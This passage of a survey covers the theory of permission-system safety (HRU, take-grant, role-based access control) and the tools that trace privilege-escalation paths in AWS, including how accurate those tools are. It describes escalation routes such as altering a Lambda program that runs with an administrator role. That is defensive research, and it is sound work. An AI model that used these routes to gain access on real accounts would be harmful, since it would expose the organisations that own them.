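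The proof also contained an error, which *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) corrected three decades later. Harrison and colleagues had assumed that an analyst could ignore deletions, because no command tests for the absence of a right. In Tripunitara and Li's counterexample, a single principal starts with a right over itself, and there are two commands, one that deletes the right and one that adds it. If the principal deletes the right and then adds it back, the right enters a cell that did not contain it just before, which counts as a leak. Without the deletion, no leak is possible. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and the problem is still NP-complete.

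But few people would call it a security failure when a principal regains a right it had at the start. Tripunitara and Li therefore questioned whether Harrison and colleagues had defined safety as they intended. The 1976 paper informally describes a leak as a right appearing "where it did not exist before". In its formal definition, "before" means just before the operation that adds the right. Tripunitara and Li argued that it was probably supposed to mean "at the start", and called this version of safety *simple-safety*. This seems right, partly because the original proof is correct under that reading.

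In another of their examples, Alice creates a new file and becomes its owner. This puts "own" in a cell that did not contain it, so the system is unsafe for ownership under the 1976 definition. Simple-safety gives the same result if the question names only the right, because the new file did not exist at the start. A more useful question also names the principal and the file, such as whether Bob could ever own the payroll records. Tripunitara and Li proved that this version is undecidable too.

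Alice's file also illustrates a problem with counting acquirable permissions. A principal that can create unlimited files can acquire unlimited permissions on them, even if none of those permissions gives it access to anyone else's resources, so a count is informative only if someone first decides which resources matter.

### The take-grant model

Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder took a different approach in 1976. They chose one small set of rules for changing permissions and studied it in detail. In their *take-grant model*, a system is a graph whose points are principals and passive objects. An arrow from x to y is marked with the rights that x has over y. Objects can have rights too, but only principals can use the four rules:

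- **Take.** If x has the right "take" over y, x may copy any right that y has over something else.
- **Grant.** If x has the right "grant" over y, x may give y a copy of any right that x has over something else.
- **Create.** x may create a new principal or object and give itself any rights over it.
- **Remove.** x may give up any of its rights over y.

Like the arrows among the four principals A, B, C and D, a take arrow lets one principal gain another's permissions. Unlike a principal that assumes a cloud role, x keeps its own rights, so it can use all of them together.

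Rights can also move against the direction of an arrow if both principals help. Suppose Alice has "take" over Bob and may read a file that Bob may not. They can get the right to Bob in four steps:

1. Bob creates a folder and gives himself "take" and "grant" over it.
2. Alice takes from Bob the right to grant things to the folder.
3. Alice grants the folder the right to read the file.
4. Bob takes that right from the folder.

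Two cooperating principals can therefore share all their rights if a take or grant arrow joins them in either direction. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, defines an *island* as a largest possible group of principals connected by such arrows. Any member of an island can obtain any right another member has.

A *bridge* connects principals on two islands through passive objects. Because objects cannot act, the directions of the arrows now matter. Either all the arrows are take arrows pointing the same way, or take arrows lead inwards from both ends to a single grant arrow, which may point either way. If two principals can both take from the same object but neither can grant to it, there is no bridge, because neither can put anything there for the other to take.

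Under the *can share* condition, a principal or object x can obtain a right over y if some principal or object s already has that right and a chain of islands and bridges connects x to s. If s is a passive object, some principal on the last island must be able to reach it along take arrows. If x is a passive object, some principal on the first island must be able to reach it along take arrows followed by one grant arrow.

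A computer can test this condition in time proportional to the size of the graph. Bishop points out that the test is fast even though principals in the take-grant model can create as many new objects as they like. Unlimited creation provides the endless tape in the general access-matrix model, but it is not enough by itself to make the safety problem undecidable. The commands must also be flexible enough to turn the new principals and objects into a computer.

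*Extending The Take-Grant Protection System* (Frank and Bishop, 1996) describes how to find every obtainable right at once. The method applies the rules until they add nothing new, and the resulting graph, called the *closure*, shows all the permissions that can be acquired in the model. The method can leave out the remove rule, because no rule requires a right to be absent. It also needs only one new object for each principal, since a second would add nothing useful. In the worst case, the work grows with the fourth power of the number of points, so doubling the number of points could make it take 16 times as long.

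### Counting the principals who must cooperate

The can-share condition assumes that every principal will help. This is cautious, but it does not distinguish a right that a principal can seize alone from one that requires a large conspiracy. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) examines how much help a principal needs to gain a right.

Snyder said that a principal *can steal* a right if it can obtain the right without any of the original owners granting it to anyone. The definition still allows the owners to act in other ways, since someone might trick them into helping. He proved that a principal can steal a right exactly when it does not already have the right and could obtain the "take" right over someone or something that does.

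He also worked out the smallest number of principals who must use a rule for a principal to gain the right. Suppose Cleo may read a file and Ann wants to. Ann is connected to Cleo only through Ben, in one of three ways.

| Arrows | Who must act | Minimum number | Can Ann steal the right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann can take from Ben, and Ben can take from Cleo | Ann | 1 | Yes |
| Ann can take from Ben, and Cleo can grant to Ben | Ann and Cleo | 2 | No |
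| Ann and Cleo can both take from Ben | Ann, Ben and Cleo | 3 | No |

In the top row, Ann takes from Ben the right to take from Cleo, then uses it to take from Cleo the right to read the file. Ben and Cleo do nothing. In the middle row, Cleo must grant the right to Ben before Ann can take it from him. In the bottom row, Ben must create a shared folder, as Bob did, because neither Ann nor Cleo can put anything where the other could take it. Ann could never get the right if Ben were a passive object.

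For larger graphs, Snyder first finds each principal's *access set*, which consists of the principal itself and everything it can take from or grant to through suitable paths of arrows. He then draws a second graph that joins two principals if their access sets overlap in a way that lets rights pass between them. The smallest number of principals who must cooperate is the number on the shortest path in the second graph from the principal who wants the right to one who can supply it.

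This is an early numerical measure of how hard a right is to obtain. A list of acquirable permissions would show the same entry for Ann in all three rows of the table, although her position is very different in each. But Snyder's measure does not account for how willing people are to help, and three compliant colleagues may be less of an obstacle than one careful administrator.

Frank and Bishop made the measure more flexible by giving each step, or each arrow, a weight and looking for the route with the lowest total weight. They would have preferred to look for the most probable route but thought this would be intractable. That seems to be a mistake, at least if the steps succeed or fail independently, because taking the negative logarithm of each probability turns the most probable route into the shortest one, which standard algorithms find quickly. It is harder to find realistic weights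 or probabilities, which the graph does not supply.

### Roles that principals gain and lose

In a large organisation, several administrators may assign people to roles, such as "cashier". Rules limit whom each administrator may add to a role or remove from it. A rule may require that the person already holds one role or does not hold another. Working out whether a user could ever obtain a role therefore means considering what all the administrators might do in combination.

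*Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* (Jha, Li and colleagues) gives the example of a bank where nobody may be both a cashier and a loan officer. In one case, a cashier can become a loan officer only with the help of three administrators. One removes the cashier role, which also removes the person's status as an employee. Another makes the person an employee again, and a third adds the loan officer role. A search that only adds roles would get stuck at the start, because the person must lose the cashier role before gaining the new one.

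Jha and colleagues proved that deciding whether a user can gain a role is PSPACE-complete in general. They also identified which features of the rules make the problem hard, and found that a rule that two roles exclude each other has the same effect on difficulty as a requirement that the user not hold some role.

| What the administrators' rules include | Difficulty of the question |
|---|---|
| Removal from roles, and requirements not to hold a role | PSPACE-complete |
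| Requirements not to hold a role, but no removal | NP-complete |
| Removal, but only requirements to hold a role | Linear time |
| Removal and mutually exclusive roles, but no other requirements | Polynomial time |

Removal makes such a large difference because it lets a user gain and lose the same roles many times before reaching another one. The shortest route to that role may therefore be exponentially long. Without removal, a user can gain each role only once, so no route has more steps than there are roles.

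Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues reached the same PSPACE result in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, partly by connecting the question to planning in artificial intelligence. A planning program receives a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions, each with conditions and effects, and looks for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Here the starting situation is the user's present roles, the goal is the new role, the actions are the changes that administrators may make, and a successful plan is an escalation path.

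A problem that is hard in the worst case may still be manageable in practice. Jha and colleagues tested two existing programs, a model checker and a logic-programming system, after removing rules that could not affect the answer. A randomly generated case with 100 roles and 250 rules was too difficult before this removal, but only 20 rules remained afterwards, and both programs then finished in under a second. In another case, with 25 roles, 57 of 79 rules remained. The model checker took 73 seconds, and the logic-programming system ran out of memory. These cases show that the number of relevant rules matters more than the number of roles, but because they were artificial, they do not show how many relevant rules a real organisation would have.

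Such analyses usually also assume that administrators' roles are separate from ordinary ones, so that no user can become an administrator. An analyst then needs to follow only the user in question, because the set of people who can change that user's roles stays the same. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato point out in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* that without this assumption, the only known method was to track every user, which produced too many combinations for practical tools. The assumption is a serious limitation, because a search for escalation paths should find users who can become administrators.

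### What richer rules cost

Li and Tripunitara found an algorithm that always correctly solves the safety problem for a well-known scheme by Graham and Denning, in which principals can create and destroy things, transfer ownership and withdraw rights. The scheme is a form of *discretionary access control*, in which owners decide who may use their files. Li and Tripunitara called it a myth that the safety problem is undecidable for all such schemes, and complained that people had drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from the 1976 proof.

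To find out whether Bob could gain a right over an existing file, the algorithm mainly checks three things:

1. whether Bob already has the right
2. whether any untrusted principal has the right in a form that it may pass on
3. whether any untrusted principal owns the file, or owns the file's owner, or owns that owner's owner, and so on

Ownership further up the chain matters because a principal that destroys another inherits what the other owned. Every principal except one at the top has exactly one owner, so the chains can't branch or loop. The running time therefore grows at most with the cube of the system's size, so a system twice as large takes at most about eight times as long.

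The rules of this scheme are more varied than the take-grant rules, but they are still fixed. Harrison and colleagues instead let a designer write any commands, and that freedom makes it possible to build a Turing machine. In general, the more a designer can express in the rules for changing permissions, the harder it is to foresee what those rules allow.

A feature that makes a system more secure can also make it harder to analyse. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studies Next Generation Access Control, an American standard in which a user may access a resource if a suitable path of arrows connects them in a graph. Commands can add and remove arrows, and a command can be set to add one arrow only if another is absent. An organisation could use this to stop the same person from both preparing and authorising pay cheques.

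Tan and colleagues proved that deciding whether a user could gain new access is NP-complete, even if each command performs only one operation. An ordinary search for a path is fast, but this path must not use two arrows that exclude each other. Their algorithm therefore runs an ordinary search on every set of compatible arrows to which no other arrow can be added. With 20 separate groups of three mutually exclusive arrows, it may have to search 3²⁰ sets, or about 3.5 billion. Tan and colleagues expect real organisations to have many small groups of mutually exclusive arrows, which is close to the worst case for the algorithm. They had not yet tested it on real systems.

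The easiest systems to analyse are usually *monotonic*, meaning that principals can gain rights but never lose them. An analyst can then keep adding whatever the rules allow without reconsidering earlier steps. The take-grant model is not strictly monotonic, because principals can give up rights, but an analyst can ignore these losses because no rule requires a right to be absent. Harrison and Ruzzo showed in 1978 that the safety problem can be undecidable even in monotonic systems, if commands can create new principals and test for two rights at once.

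Following arrows through a permission graph, as in the example with A, B, C and D, therefore gives an exact answer only if the graph includes every arrow that anyone could add later, each step depends on a single arrow, and no step rules out another. If some steps need two permissions together, the analyst can instead build up the full set of obtainable permissions, as Frank and Bishop's closure does. But if gaining one permission means losing another, both methods can report routes that nobody could follow, such as one that requires the same person to prepare and authorise a cheque.

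If the graph includes every arrow that could ever exist, a search that ignores conflicts between arrows may find false routes but will not miss a real one, so its result is either "no" or "maybe", as with Miller's bound. A search of only today's arrows can also miss routes that a later command would open. Jha and colleagues note that studies of how intruders move through computer networks can often assume monotonicity, because an intruder who gains a privilege usually keeps it.

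## How do cloud security tools trace the paths between permissions?

No single method can solve the safety problem for every permission system, but the administrators of a cloud account can ask the narrower question of which principals can act as which others under today's policies. Several security tools answer it in roughly the same way. They work out what each principal may do, build a permission graph from the results and search the graph for paths. Much of this work concerns AWS, where even the first step is difficult.

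### How AWS decides whether to allow a request

Six main kinds of policy can affect a request on AWS, such as a request to read a file or take on a role.

| Policy | Where an administrator attaches it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | A user, a role or a group of users | Grants permissions to those principals |
| Resource policy | A resource, such as a file store | Grants particular principals access to the resource |
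| Trust policy | A role | Names the principals that may take on the role |
| Permissions boundary | A user or role | Limits what identity policies can grant to that principal |
| Service control policy | An organisation, or some of its accounts | Limits what principals in those accounts can do |
| Resource control policy | An organisation, or some of its accounts | Limits what anyone can do with resources in those accounts |

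Unless a policy explicitly denies the request, the policies combine in two ways, as AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains. Within one account, identity and resource policies add up, so a grant in either is usually enough. Boundaries and organisation-wide limits grant nothing, and a request must fall within all of them. For a resource that has no policy of its own, the result is:

usable permissions = (identity policies ∩ boundary ∩ organisation-wide limits) − explicit denials

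The symbol ∩ means that only permissions found in every set remain.

SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), a security company's account of its free analysis tool, gives an example of how much a boundary can change. A company has a role for deploying programs on Lambda, an AWS service that runs code on request. The role is allowed to pass other roles to services, and a program on the service can then use the passed role's permissions.

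| Permission | In the identity policy | In the boundary | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change a program's code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass a role to a service | Yes | No | No |
| Create a group of logs | No | Yes | No |
| Write log entries | No | Yes | No |

The deployment role's identity policy alone would let it create a program that runs with an administrator's permissions. The boundary prevents this, but a reader could easily miss the effect because the boundary contains no denial and no reference to passing roles. SpecterOps concluded that the escalation path does not exist, which is correct for this arrow. But the deployment role can still change the code of existing programs. If one of them already runs with an administrator's role, the deployment role can gain administrator permissions by changing that program's code.

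Resource policies complicate tracing because each service has its own rules. SpecterOps explains that for file storage, a grant in either the identity policy or the resource policy is enough within one account, but a request from another account needs a grant in both. An identity policy can grant access to an encryption key only if the key's own policy allows the account to grant access this way.

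Taking on a role always requires a trust policy that allows it. SpecterOps's tool also requires the principal's own policies to grant it, even within one account. This may be too strict, because AWS (2025) says that a resource policy that directly names a user in the same account can grant access even if the user's own policies don't. The user's permissions boundary doesn't restrict such a grant either, but a role's boundary does restrict a grant from a resource policy that names the role.

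Many policies also include conditions. A grant might apply only to requests from a certain network address, or only if the user has signed in with a second factor. A tool that examines policies before anyone makes a request can't determine whether these conditions will hold, so it needs to allow for "unknown" as well as "true" and "false". SpecterOps chose to err on the side of drawing arrows, so its tool keeps a grant unless it can rule the grant out, and ignores a denial unless it can confirm that the denial applies.

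AWS provides a simulator for testing policies, but each call tests one operation by one principal in one account. To test a chain of four steps across three accounts, an analyst would have to guess the chain first and then make many calls.

### From policies to paths

Principal Mapper, often called PMapper, is an open-source tool that Erik Steringer developed at the security company NCC Group. It turns an AWS account's policies into a graph in five steps:

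1. **Collect.** The tool downloads the account's users, roles and policies, along with any limits from the wider organisation.
2. **Evaluate.** It imitates AWS's decision rules on the analyst's own computer, so it can test many combinations without calling AWS's simulator.
3. **Draw arrows.** An arrow joins two users or roles if the first can authenticate as the second.
4. **Mark administrators.** The tool labels the principals that already have full control of the account.
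5. **Search.** It looks for paths from other principals to administrators.

The second step has become more thorough. Steringer (2021) announced in *Tool Release* that the tool now accounted for boundaries, service control policies, session policies (which restrict a single temporary session) and the resource policies of four services. Each addition can remove arrows that an earlier version would have drawn, and resource policies can also add new ones.

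A single arrow may depend on several permissions. For example, a principal can authenticate as a role through a virtual machine only if it is allowed to launch the machine and pass the role to it, and the role's trust policy allows virtual machines to use the role.

The graph also helps answer questions about particular resources, such as who can read a stored file. NCC Group's *Principal Mapper* gives the example of a user who lacks permission to read the file but can launch a virtual machine that has it. The tool first checks whether each principal has permission itself, then whether it can reach another principal that does. The user in the example has more freedom than the visitors to Karp's web server, who could see a secret file only as the server sent it, because someone who controls the machine can use its role for anything the role permits.

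PMapper's graph describes the account as it was on the day someone collected its policies. A clean result therefore does not prove that the account is safe, and someone has to collect the policies again whenever an administrator changes them.

### Unit 42's five principals

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a tool on top of PMapper to remove the paths PMapper finds. Unit 42's *IAM-Deescalate* illustrates the method with a graph of three users (A, C and E) and two roles (B and D).

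User A is allowed to take on role B. Role B can act as user C by setting a new password or creating a new access key for C. It can also act as role D by passing D to a virtual machine that B controls. C and D are administrators. No permissions connect user E to the others in either direction.

| Principal | Can act as directly | Can act as through others | Path to an administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
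| User A | B | C, D | A → B → C and A → B → D |
| Role B | C, D | Nobody else | B → C and B → D |
| User C | Nobody else | Nobody else | Already an administrator |
| Role D | Nobody else | Nobody else | Already an administrator |
| User E | Nobody else | Nobody else | None |

IAM-Deescalate counts a principal as risky if it is not an administrator but has a path to one. Unit 42 called B the only risky principal in this graph, but A also fits this definition because A can take on B's permissions.

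The proposed remedy protects A anyway. The tool divides the graph into administrators and everyone else, then cuts every arrow from the second group to the first. Every path from a non-administrator to an administrator includes at least one of these arrows, so no path remains. Here the tool cuts three arrows, all from B: the new password, the new access key and the virtual machine. If it cut only the first, B could still use an access key to act as C. A keeps its arrow to B and can still use B's ordinary permissions.

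IAM-Deescalate cuts an arrow by giving B a policy that explicitly denies a permission the arrow needs. The denial overrides B's existing policies, so nobody has to edit them. If an arrow needs several permissions, denying one is enough, and the administrator may be able to choose which. Palo Alto Networks' *IAM-Deescalate helps mitigate privilege escalation risk in AWS identity and access management* includes a sample plan with two alternative denials for the same arrow. It also warns that a denial can disrupt work if the principal needed the permission. People therefore review the plan before it is applied and can undo it afterwards.

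No chain starts or ends at user E, but E could still have significant power, because the graph leaves out the permissions that E holds directly, which might include access to the company's payroll. The division into two groups also leaves out differences in permissions between members of the same group. If A and B are both ordinary principals and B can read medical records that A can't, the arrow from A to B matters even if neither can ever become an administrator, but IAM-Deescalate doesn't remove that arrow.

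### Five ways to acquire a permission

A tool can draw an arrow only if its developers know that a certain kind of permission lets one principal gain another's permissions. In *TAC*, Hu and Khurshid (2023) looked for such permissions systematically by reviewing the documentation for more than 14,000 AWS operations, and they sorted the results into five categories.

| Category | How a principal acquires permissions | Templates |
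|---|---|---|
| Permission request | It asks the access-control system for more permissions, for example by attaching a policy to itself | 15 |
| Permission delegation | It gets another service to request the change on its behalf | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | It joins something that already has the permissions, such as a group of users | 6 |
| Code execution | It runs code that has another principal's permissions | 42 |
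| Credential takeover | It creates or resets another principal's key or password | 7 |

A *template* records that permissions can pass from one type of principal to another, such as from a group to a user, and lists the operations that allow this. About two-thirds of the 219 templates involve delegation. Someone who looks only for permissions that plainly concern access, such as the right to edit policies, will therefore miss many kinds of route. These figures don't measure how common each route is in real accounts, since one template may apply to thousands of principals and another to none.

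Hu and Khurshid's tool, TAC, draws its arrows in the direction in which permissions travel, so an arrow runs from a role to the user who takes it on. Each arrow is either open or closed. A principal's permissions, written 𝒜(e), grow according to this rule:

new 𝒜(e) = old 𝒜(e) ∪ the permissions of every principal with an open arrow to e

TAC applies the rule until nothing changes. It then checks whether the principal under study can use any of its permissions to open a closed arrow. If so, TAC opens the arrow and applies the rule again. It reports an escalation path if the principal obtains the permission the analyst asked about. Frank and Bishop's closure for the take-grant model works in much the same way.

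Hu and Khurshid's main example is a simplified version of the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed the records of more than 100 million customers. An intruder controls a virtual machine that runs with role 2. Role 2 cannot read the stored customer files, but it is allowed to take on role 1, which can read them.

| Stage | Relevant permissions available to the machine |
|---|---|
| At the start, from role 2 | Take on role 1 |
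| After the arrow from role 1 opens | Take on role 1, read the customer files |

The rule only adds permissions, although a principal on AWS gives up its own permissions while it uses a role. TAC's result therefore lists every permission the machine could use at some point, but not necessarily all at once.

TAC also has a version for companies that don't want to show an outside analyst all of their policies. The company chooses which principals to disclose, and the tool queries it for details such as whether a certain role has a certain permission. The company may decline any query, and a model trained on earlier cases selects the queries most likely to reveal a path. Partial disclosure can be enough to prove that a path exists, because the proof requires only the permissions along that path. If the tool finds no path, one may still exist in the parts of the account that the company kept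 hidden.

### Catalogues of escalation paths

Most tools have relied on lists that security researchers compiled from experience. In 2018, Spencer Gietzen of Rhino Security Labs published 21 permissions or combinations of permissions that could lead to full control of an AWS account. The company's *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation* credits earlier research at the security company CyberArk on "shadow admins", principals that are not designated as administrators but can obtain the same power.

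The list then grew as other researchers tested and extended it:

| Year | Catalogue | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Gietzen's list | 21 |
| 2021 | IAM Vulnerable, a practice environment by Seth Art | 31 |
| 2025 | pathfinding.cloud, Art's library at the monitoring company Datadog | 65 |

In between, a researcher at the security company Bishop Fox tried out all 21 of Gietzen's methods, and the company's *Escalator to the Cloud* sorted them into five rough categories for people who set permissions. Art found most of the ten additions in IAM Vulnerable by reading PMapper's source code, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025). *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (Art, June 2026) reported more than a dozen further paths, which Art found with the help of AI and confirmed with automated tests.

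These numbers grew partly because new services tend to bring new versions of old routes, and partly because pathfinding.cloud counts variants of the same method separately. They therefore don't measure how insecure AWS has become. TAC's 219 templates are a different unit, since one template can cover several operations.

Datadog also sorts paths into five categories, but defines them differently. It separates paths that pass a role to a new resource from paths that alter a resource that already has a role. This helps defenders because the second kind doesn't require permission to pass roles, so restricting that permission won't stop it.

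Each entry in pathfinding.cloud also lists what else must be true before the path works. Permission to change the code of a Lambda program, for example, leads to new permissions only if:

- the account contains such a program
- the program runs with a role
- the role has permissions that the principal lacks
- the principal, or something else, runs the program after the change

The same permission can therefore give one principal full control of an account and give another no new access. A graph shows this difference only if it includes the programs and their roles.

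### From attack graphs to BloodHound

The method cloud tools use comes from research on computer networks. An *attack graph* shows all the ways an intruder could reach some goal, such as control of a database server. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, mentions an early version by Dacier called a privilege graph. Each point in it is a set of privileges, and each arrow is a weakness that leads from one set to another. Dacier also proposed measuring the average effort an intruder would need to succeed.

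For years, security testers drew attack graphs by hand. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* calls this impractical for graphs with more than about a hundred points, and proposes generating them with a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever enter a forbidden state. A model checker normally stops at the first route it finds to such a state. Jha, Sheyner and Wing modified one to return every successful route and leave out any state from which the intruder could not succeed.

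Jha, Sheyner and Wing also studied which steps to block. Suppose an intruder has three routes: the first needs steps p and q, the second q and r, and the third r and s. Blocking q and r stops all three routes, but blocking any single step doesn't. Finding the smallest set of steps that stops every route is NP-complete in general, so they used a method that repeatedly picks the step that blocks the most remaining routes. They proved a limit on how much larger the resulting set can be than the smallest one.

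This is difficult because one measure can remove arrows in many places. If a defender can cut each arrow separately and only wants to keep one point from reaching another, standard algorithms quickly find the smallest set of arrows to cut. Cloud permissions fall between these cases, since one policy may support hundreds of arrows, and removing an arrow may require an administrator to change two or three policies.

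When analysts could estimate the chances of particular events, Jha, Sheyner and Wing treated the graph as a Markov decision process and calculated the probability that the best possible attack would succeed. Turner and colleagues later used the same kind of model to define POWER, but did not fix the goal in advance.

Heat-ray, by Dunagan and colleagues, also doesn't need a named goal. When an administrator rejects a proposed change, Heat-ray revises its estimate of how undesirable similar changes would be and uses the new estimate in its next proposals. This is useful in a large organisation, where nobody could label every arrow as necessary or unnecessary beforehand.

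Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder released BloodHound in 2016 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. It maps Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many organisations use to manage accounts and computers. *Six Degrees of Domain Admin* (2016), the summary of their talk, describes how testers would gain access to one machine, look for new credentials and repeat. They would see the full path only after they had finished, and it was not necessarily the shortest.

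BloodHound collects the relationships, then searches them. In an example from the talk by Robbins and his colleagues, Bob is an administrator of Steve's computer, and Steve is an administrator of Mary's. Bob is therefore effectively an administrator of Mary's computer, even if nobody intended it. *Finding Our Path*, a later presentation by Robbins, Vazarkar and Schroeder, compared BloodHound to Google Maps and acknowledged Heat-ray and a French government project on Active Directory as earlier work.

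### BloodHound's extension to AWS

BloodHound at first covered only Active Directory and a limited number of relationships. By 2025, according to its developer, SpecterOps (2025), it also covered Microsoft's cloud identity system and paths between an organisation's own network and the cloud. In July 2026, SpecterOps announced an AWS extension for BloodHound Enterprise, the commercial version, and invited customers to apply for a trial.

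The extension covers ten AWS services and, according to SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026), more than 20 types of resource and 150 types of relationship. It evaluates all six kinds of policy in the table above and can follow a path from one account to another. Paths between accounts matter because a trust policy that names another account may in practice admit any principal in that account, including principals created after the policy.

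*Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) gives an example of such a path. An automated deployment system in a development account has no direct access to the production account, where the company runs its live services. But the system can change a program that runs with a more powerful role. That role can take on a deployment role in another account, and the deployment role can reach production. No single policy grants the development account access to production. BloodHound shows the whole path and helps defenders find a *choke point*, a relationship that many paths depend on, so they can break all of those paths with one change.

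In August, SpecterOps published more detail about the method alongside AWSHound, which prepares AWS data for BloodHound's free version. Unlike PMapper, AWSHound represents resources such as programs, virtual machines and encryption keys as separate points. A path can therefore run from a user to a program, then to the role the program uses, and end at a key.

The graph has 156 kinds of arrow, but the path search follows only 36 of them. The others record facts that do not, by themselves, let an intruder go further. If a role's trust policy names Alice, the graph includes an arrow to show it, but the search follows a different arrow, which appears only if Alice also has permission to take on the role. Permission to decrypt data with a key does not extend a path either, because it gives Alice data rather than a new identity. This default is sensible, although a decrypted file could contain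 a credential that leads further.

AWSHound also deals with steps that need several permissions at once, which an ordinary path search handles badly. A principal that can create roles, attach policies to them and take on roles can make itself an administrator, though any one of these permissions alone may give it little. AWSHound checks for the combination before the search begins and draws one arrow from the principal to the whole account. It records the permissions behind the arrow so a defender can see which policy to change.

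In one organisation with over 500 accounts, AWSHound produced about 160,000 points and 10.5 million arrows, or roughly 65 per point. Processing took around 15 minutes, most of it spent computing which arrows to draw.

### Which questions the tools answer

The tools use similar graphs, but they help people make different decisions.

| Tool | Main question |
|---|---|
| Principal Mapper | Who can become an administrator, and who can perform a given operation through another principal? |
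| IAM-Deescalate | Which permissions should we deny so that no other principal can become an administrator? |
| TAC | Can this principal obtain this particular permission? |
| Heat-ray | Which few arrows should we cut to limit an intruder's spread through the whole organisation? |
| BloodHound | How could someone get from this principal to that resource, and which change would break the most paths? |

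Some tools start from known patterns instead. Prowler's *Attack Paths* documents a set of ready-made searches for AWS, some of them based on pathfinding.cloud. One looks for virtual machines that are open to the internet and can read sensitive files. Users can also write their own searches. This approach suits a team that wants a quick check for familiar problems, but a ready-made search can find only patterns that someone has already described.

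Which arrows to cut depends on what access a company wants to prevent. In Unit 42's graph, a company worried only about user A could cut the arrow from A to B. Role B could still become an administrator, so a company that wants to stop every non-administrator from becoming one needs all three of IAM-Deescalate's cuts. Those three cuts would not stop A from reaching a file that only B can read.

None of these decisions requires a total of the permissions a principal could acquire. The nearest equivalent is a chart in Kohler's announcement that traces everything an intruder could reach by taking over an outside supplier's access.

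## How accurate are the graphs these tools produce?

A permission graph can leave out an escalation path that works or include one that doesn't. Most published tests measure only the missed paths, probably because it is easier to plant an escalation path and see whether a tool finds it than to prove that an account contains none.

### Paths that tools miss

Hu and Khurshid compared their tool, TAC, with the free tools Principal Mapper, Pacu and Cloudsplaining. Pacu and Cloudsplaining mainly look for known patterns. In each test case, a particular principal could eventually obtain a particular permission, and the tool had to find out how.

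A language model wrote 500 of the cases from AWS documentation and published research on escalation, and people then checked every step. Another 31 were the small practice cases in IAM Vulnerable. A cloud security startup supplied the last two, which were real company configurations with paths of at least five steps.

| Tool | Missed of 500 generated cases | Missed of 31 practice cases | Missed of 2 real cases |
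|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Principal Mapper | 60 (12%) | 9 (29%) | 2 |
| Pacu | 100 (20%) | 10 (32%) | 2 |
| Cloudsplaining | 130 (26%) | 12 (39%) | 2 |

TAC's perfect score may overstate its accuracy, because Hu and Khurshid based both its templates and the generated cases on AWS documentation and much of the same earlier research. TAC could miss an escalation method that appears in none of those sources and still get a perfect score. The two real cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they suggest that tools that handle short paths may fail on long ones.

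The older tools' scores on the practice cases have better support, because they match the results of an earlier test by a company that made none of these tools. In September 2021, Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* reported that Principal Mapper found 22 of the 31 paths, Pacu 21 and Cloudsplaining 19, the same as in the table. A fourth tool, AWSPX, found 14.

Hu and Khurshid's explanation of why Principal Mapper misses paths conflicts with Bishop Fox's results. Hu and Khurshid wrote that it entirely overlooks paths in which a principal runs code with another's permissions or takes over another's credentials. But Bishop Fox found that it detected paths in which a principal changes the code of an existing Lambda program or creates an access key for another user. The miss rates are therefore more reliable than Hu and Khurshid's explanation of them.

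Using more than one tool helps a lot. According to Bishop Fox's results, Principal Mapper and Pacu together would have found 28 of the 31 paths. None of the four tools found the other three.

Coverage also goes out of date as AWS adds services and researchers discover new methods. In 2025, Datadog Security Labs found that 27 of the 65 paths in its catalogue (42%) were missed by every open-source tool it tested. The share in Bishop Fox's test was about 10%, but the two tests used different lists of paths and different tools, so the figures don't measure a trend. A tool that detected all 65 paths but received no updates would have missed at least a sixth of the known paths by June 2026, when Art reported more than a dozen new ones.

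The choice of paths can also decide which tool ranks first. haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* reports that the scanners' coverage ranged from 7% to 93%, but 25 of the 57 paths came from the catalogue of cloud-audit, the author's own tool, as the author acknowledges. On the other 32 paths, Prowler did best. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding Labs* describes ready-made vulnerable setups that companies can deploy in an AWS account to check such rankings themselves.

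### Paths that do not exist

Every case Hu and Khurshid tested contained a real path, so they did not measure false alarms. They asserted that none of the four tools raises any, because each reports only complete paths whose steps would all work. Bishop Fox's findings contradict this, since in 2021 Pacu and Cloudsplaining listed possible escalations even when an account lacked something the path needed. The claim is true of TAC only to the extent that its templates describe AWS correctly.

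Bishop Fox wrote some test cases to catch false negatives, each with a real path that a less thorough tool would miss, and others to catch false positives, each with an apparent path that would not work.

| Situation | Is there a real path? | Tools that handled it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Two policies each grant part of what the path needs | Yes | Principal Mapper, Pacu |
| One policy grants a permission and another denies it | No | Principal Mapper, Pacu |
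| The permission applies only to a resource that gives no new access | No | Principal Mapper, AWSPX |
| The path runs through a second role | Yes | Principal Mapper, AWSPX |
| The grant has a condition attached | Depends on the condition | None |

Each tool has to re-create AWS's decision rules, and most of these errors arise because its developers simplified them. Cloudsplaining examined one policy at a time, so it could not detect when a second policy denied what the first allowed. AWSPX ignored all denials. Developers can correct such faults, and Bishop Fox expected its results to become outdated quickly.

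Conditions are harder to handle. In one of Bishop Fox's cases, a grant applied only to credentials issued before 2020, so nobody could use it any more. A tool could work that out with enough effort, but it can't check a condition on a request's network address before the request is made. If its developer assumes that such conditions are met, the tool will raise false alarms, but assuming they aren't will make it miss real paths.

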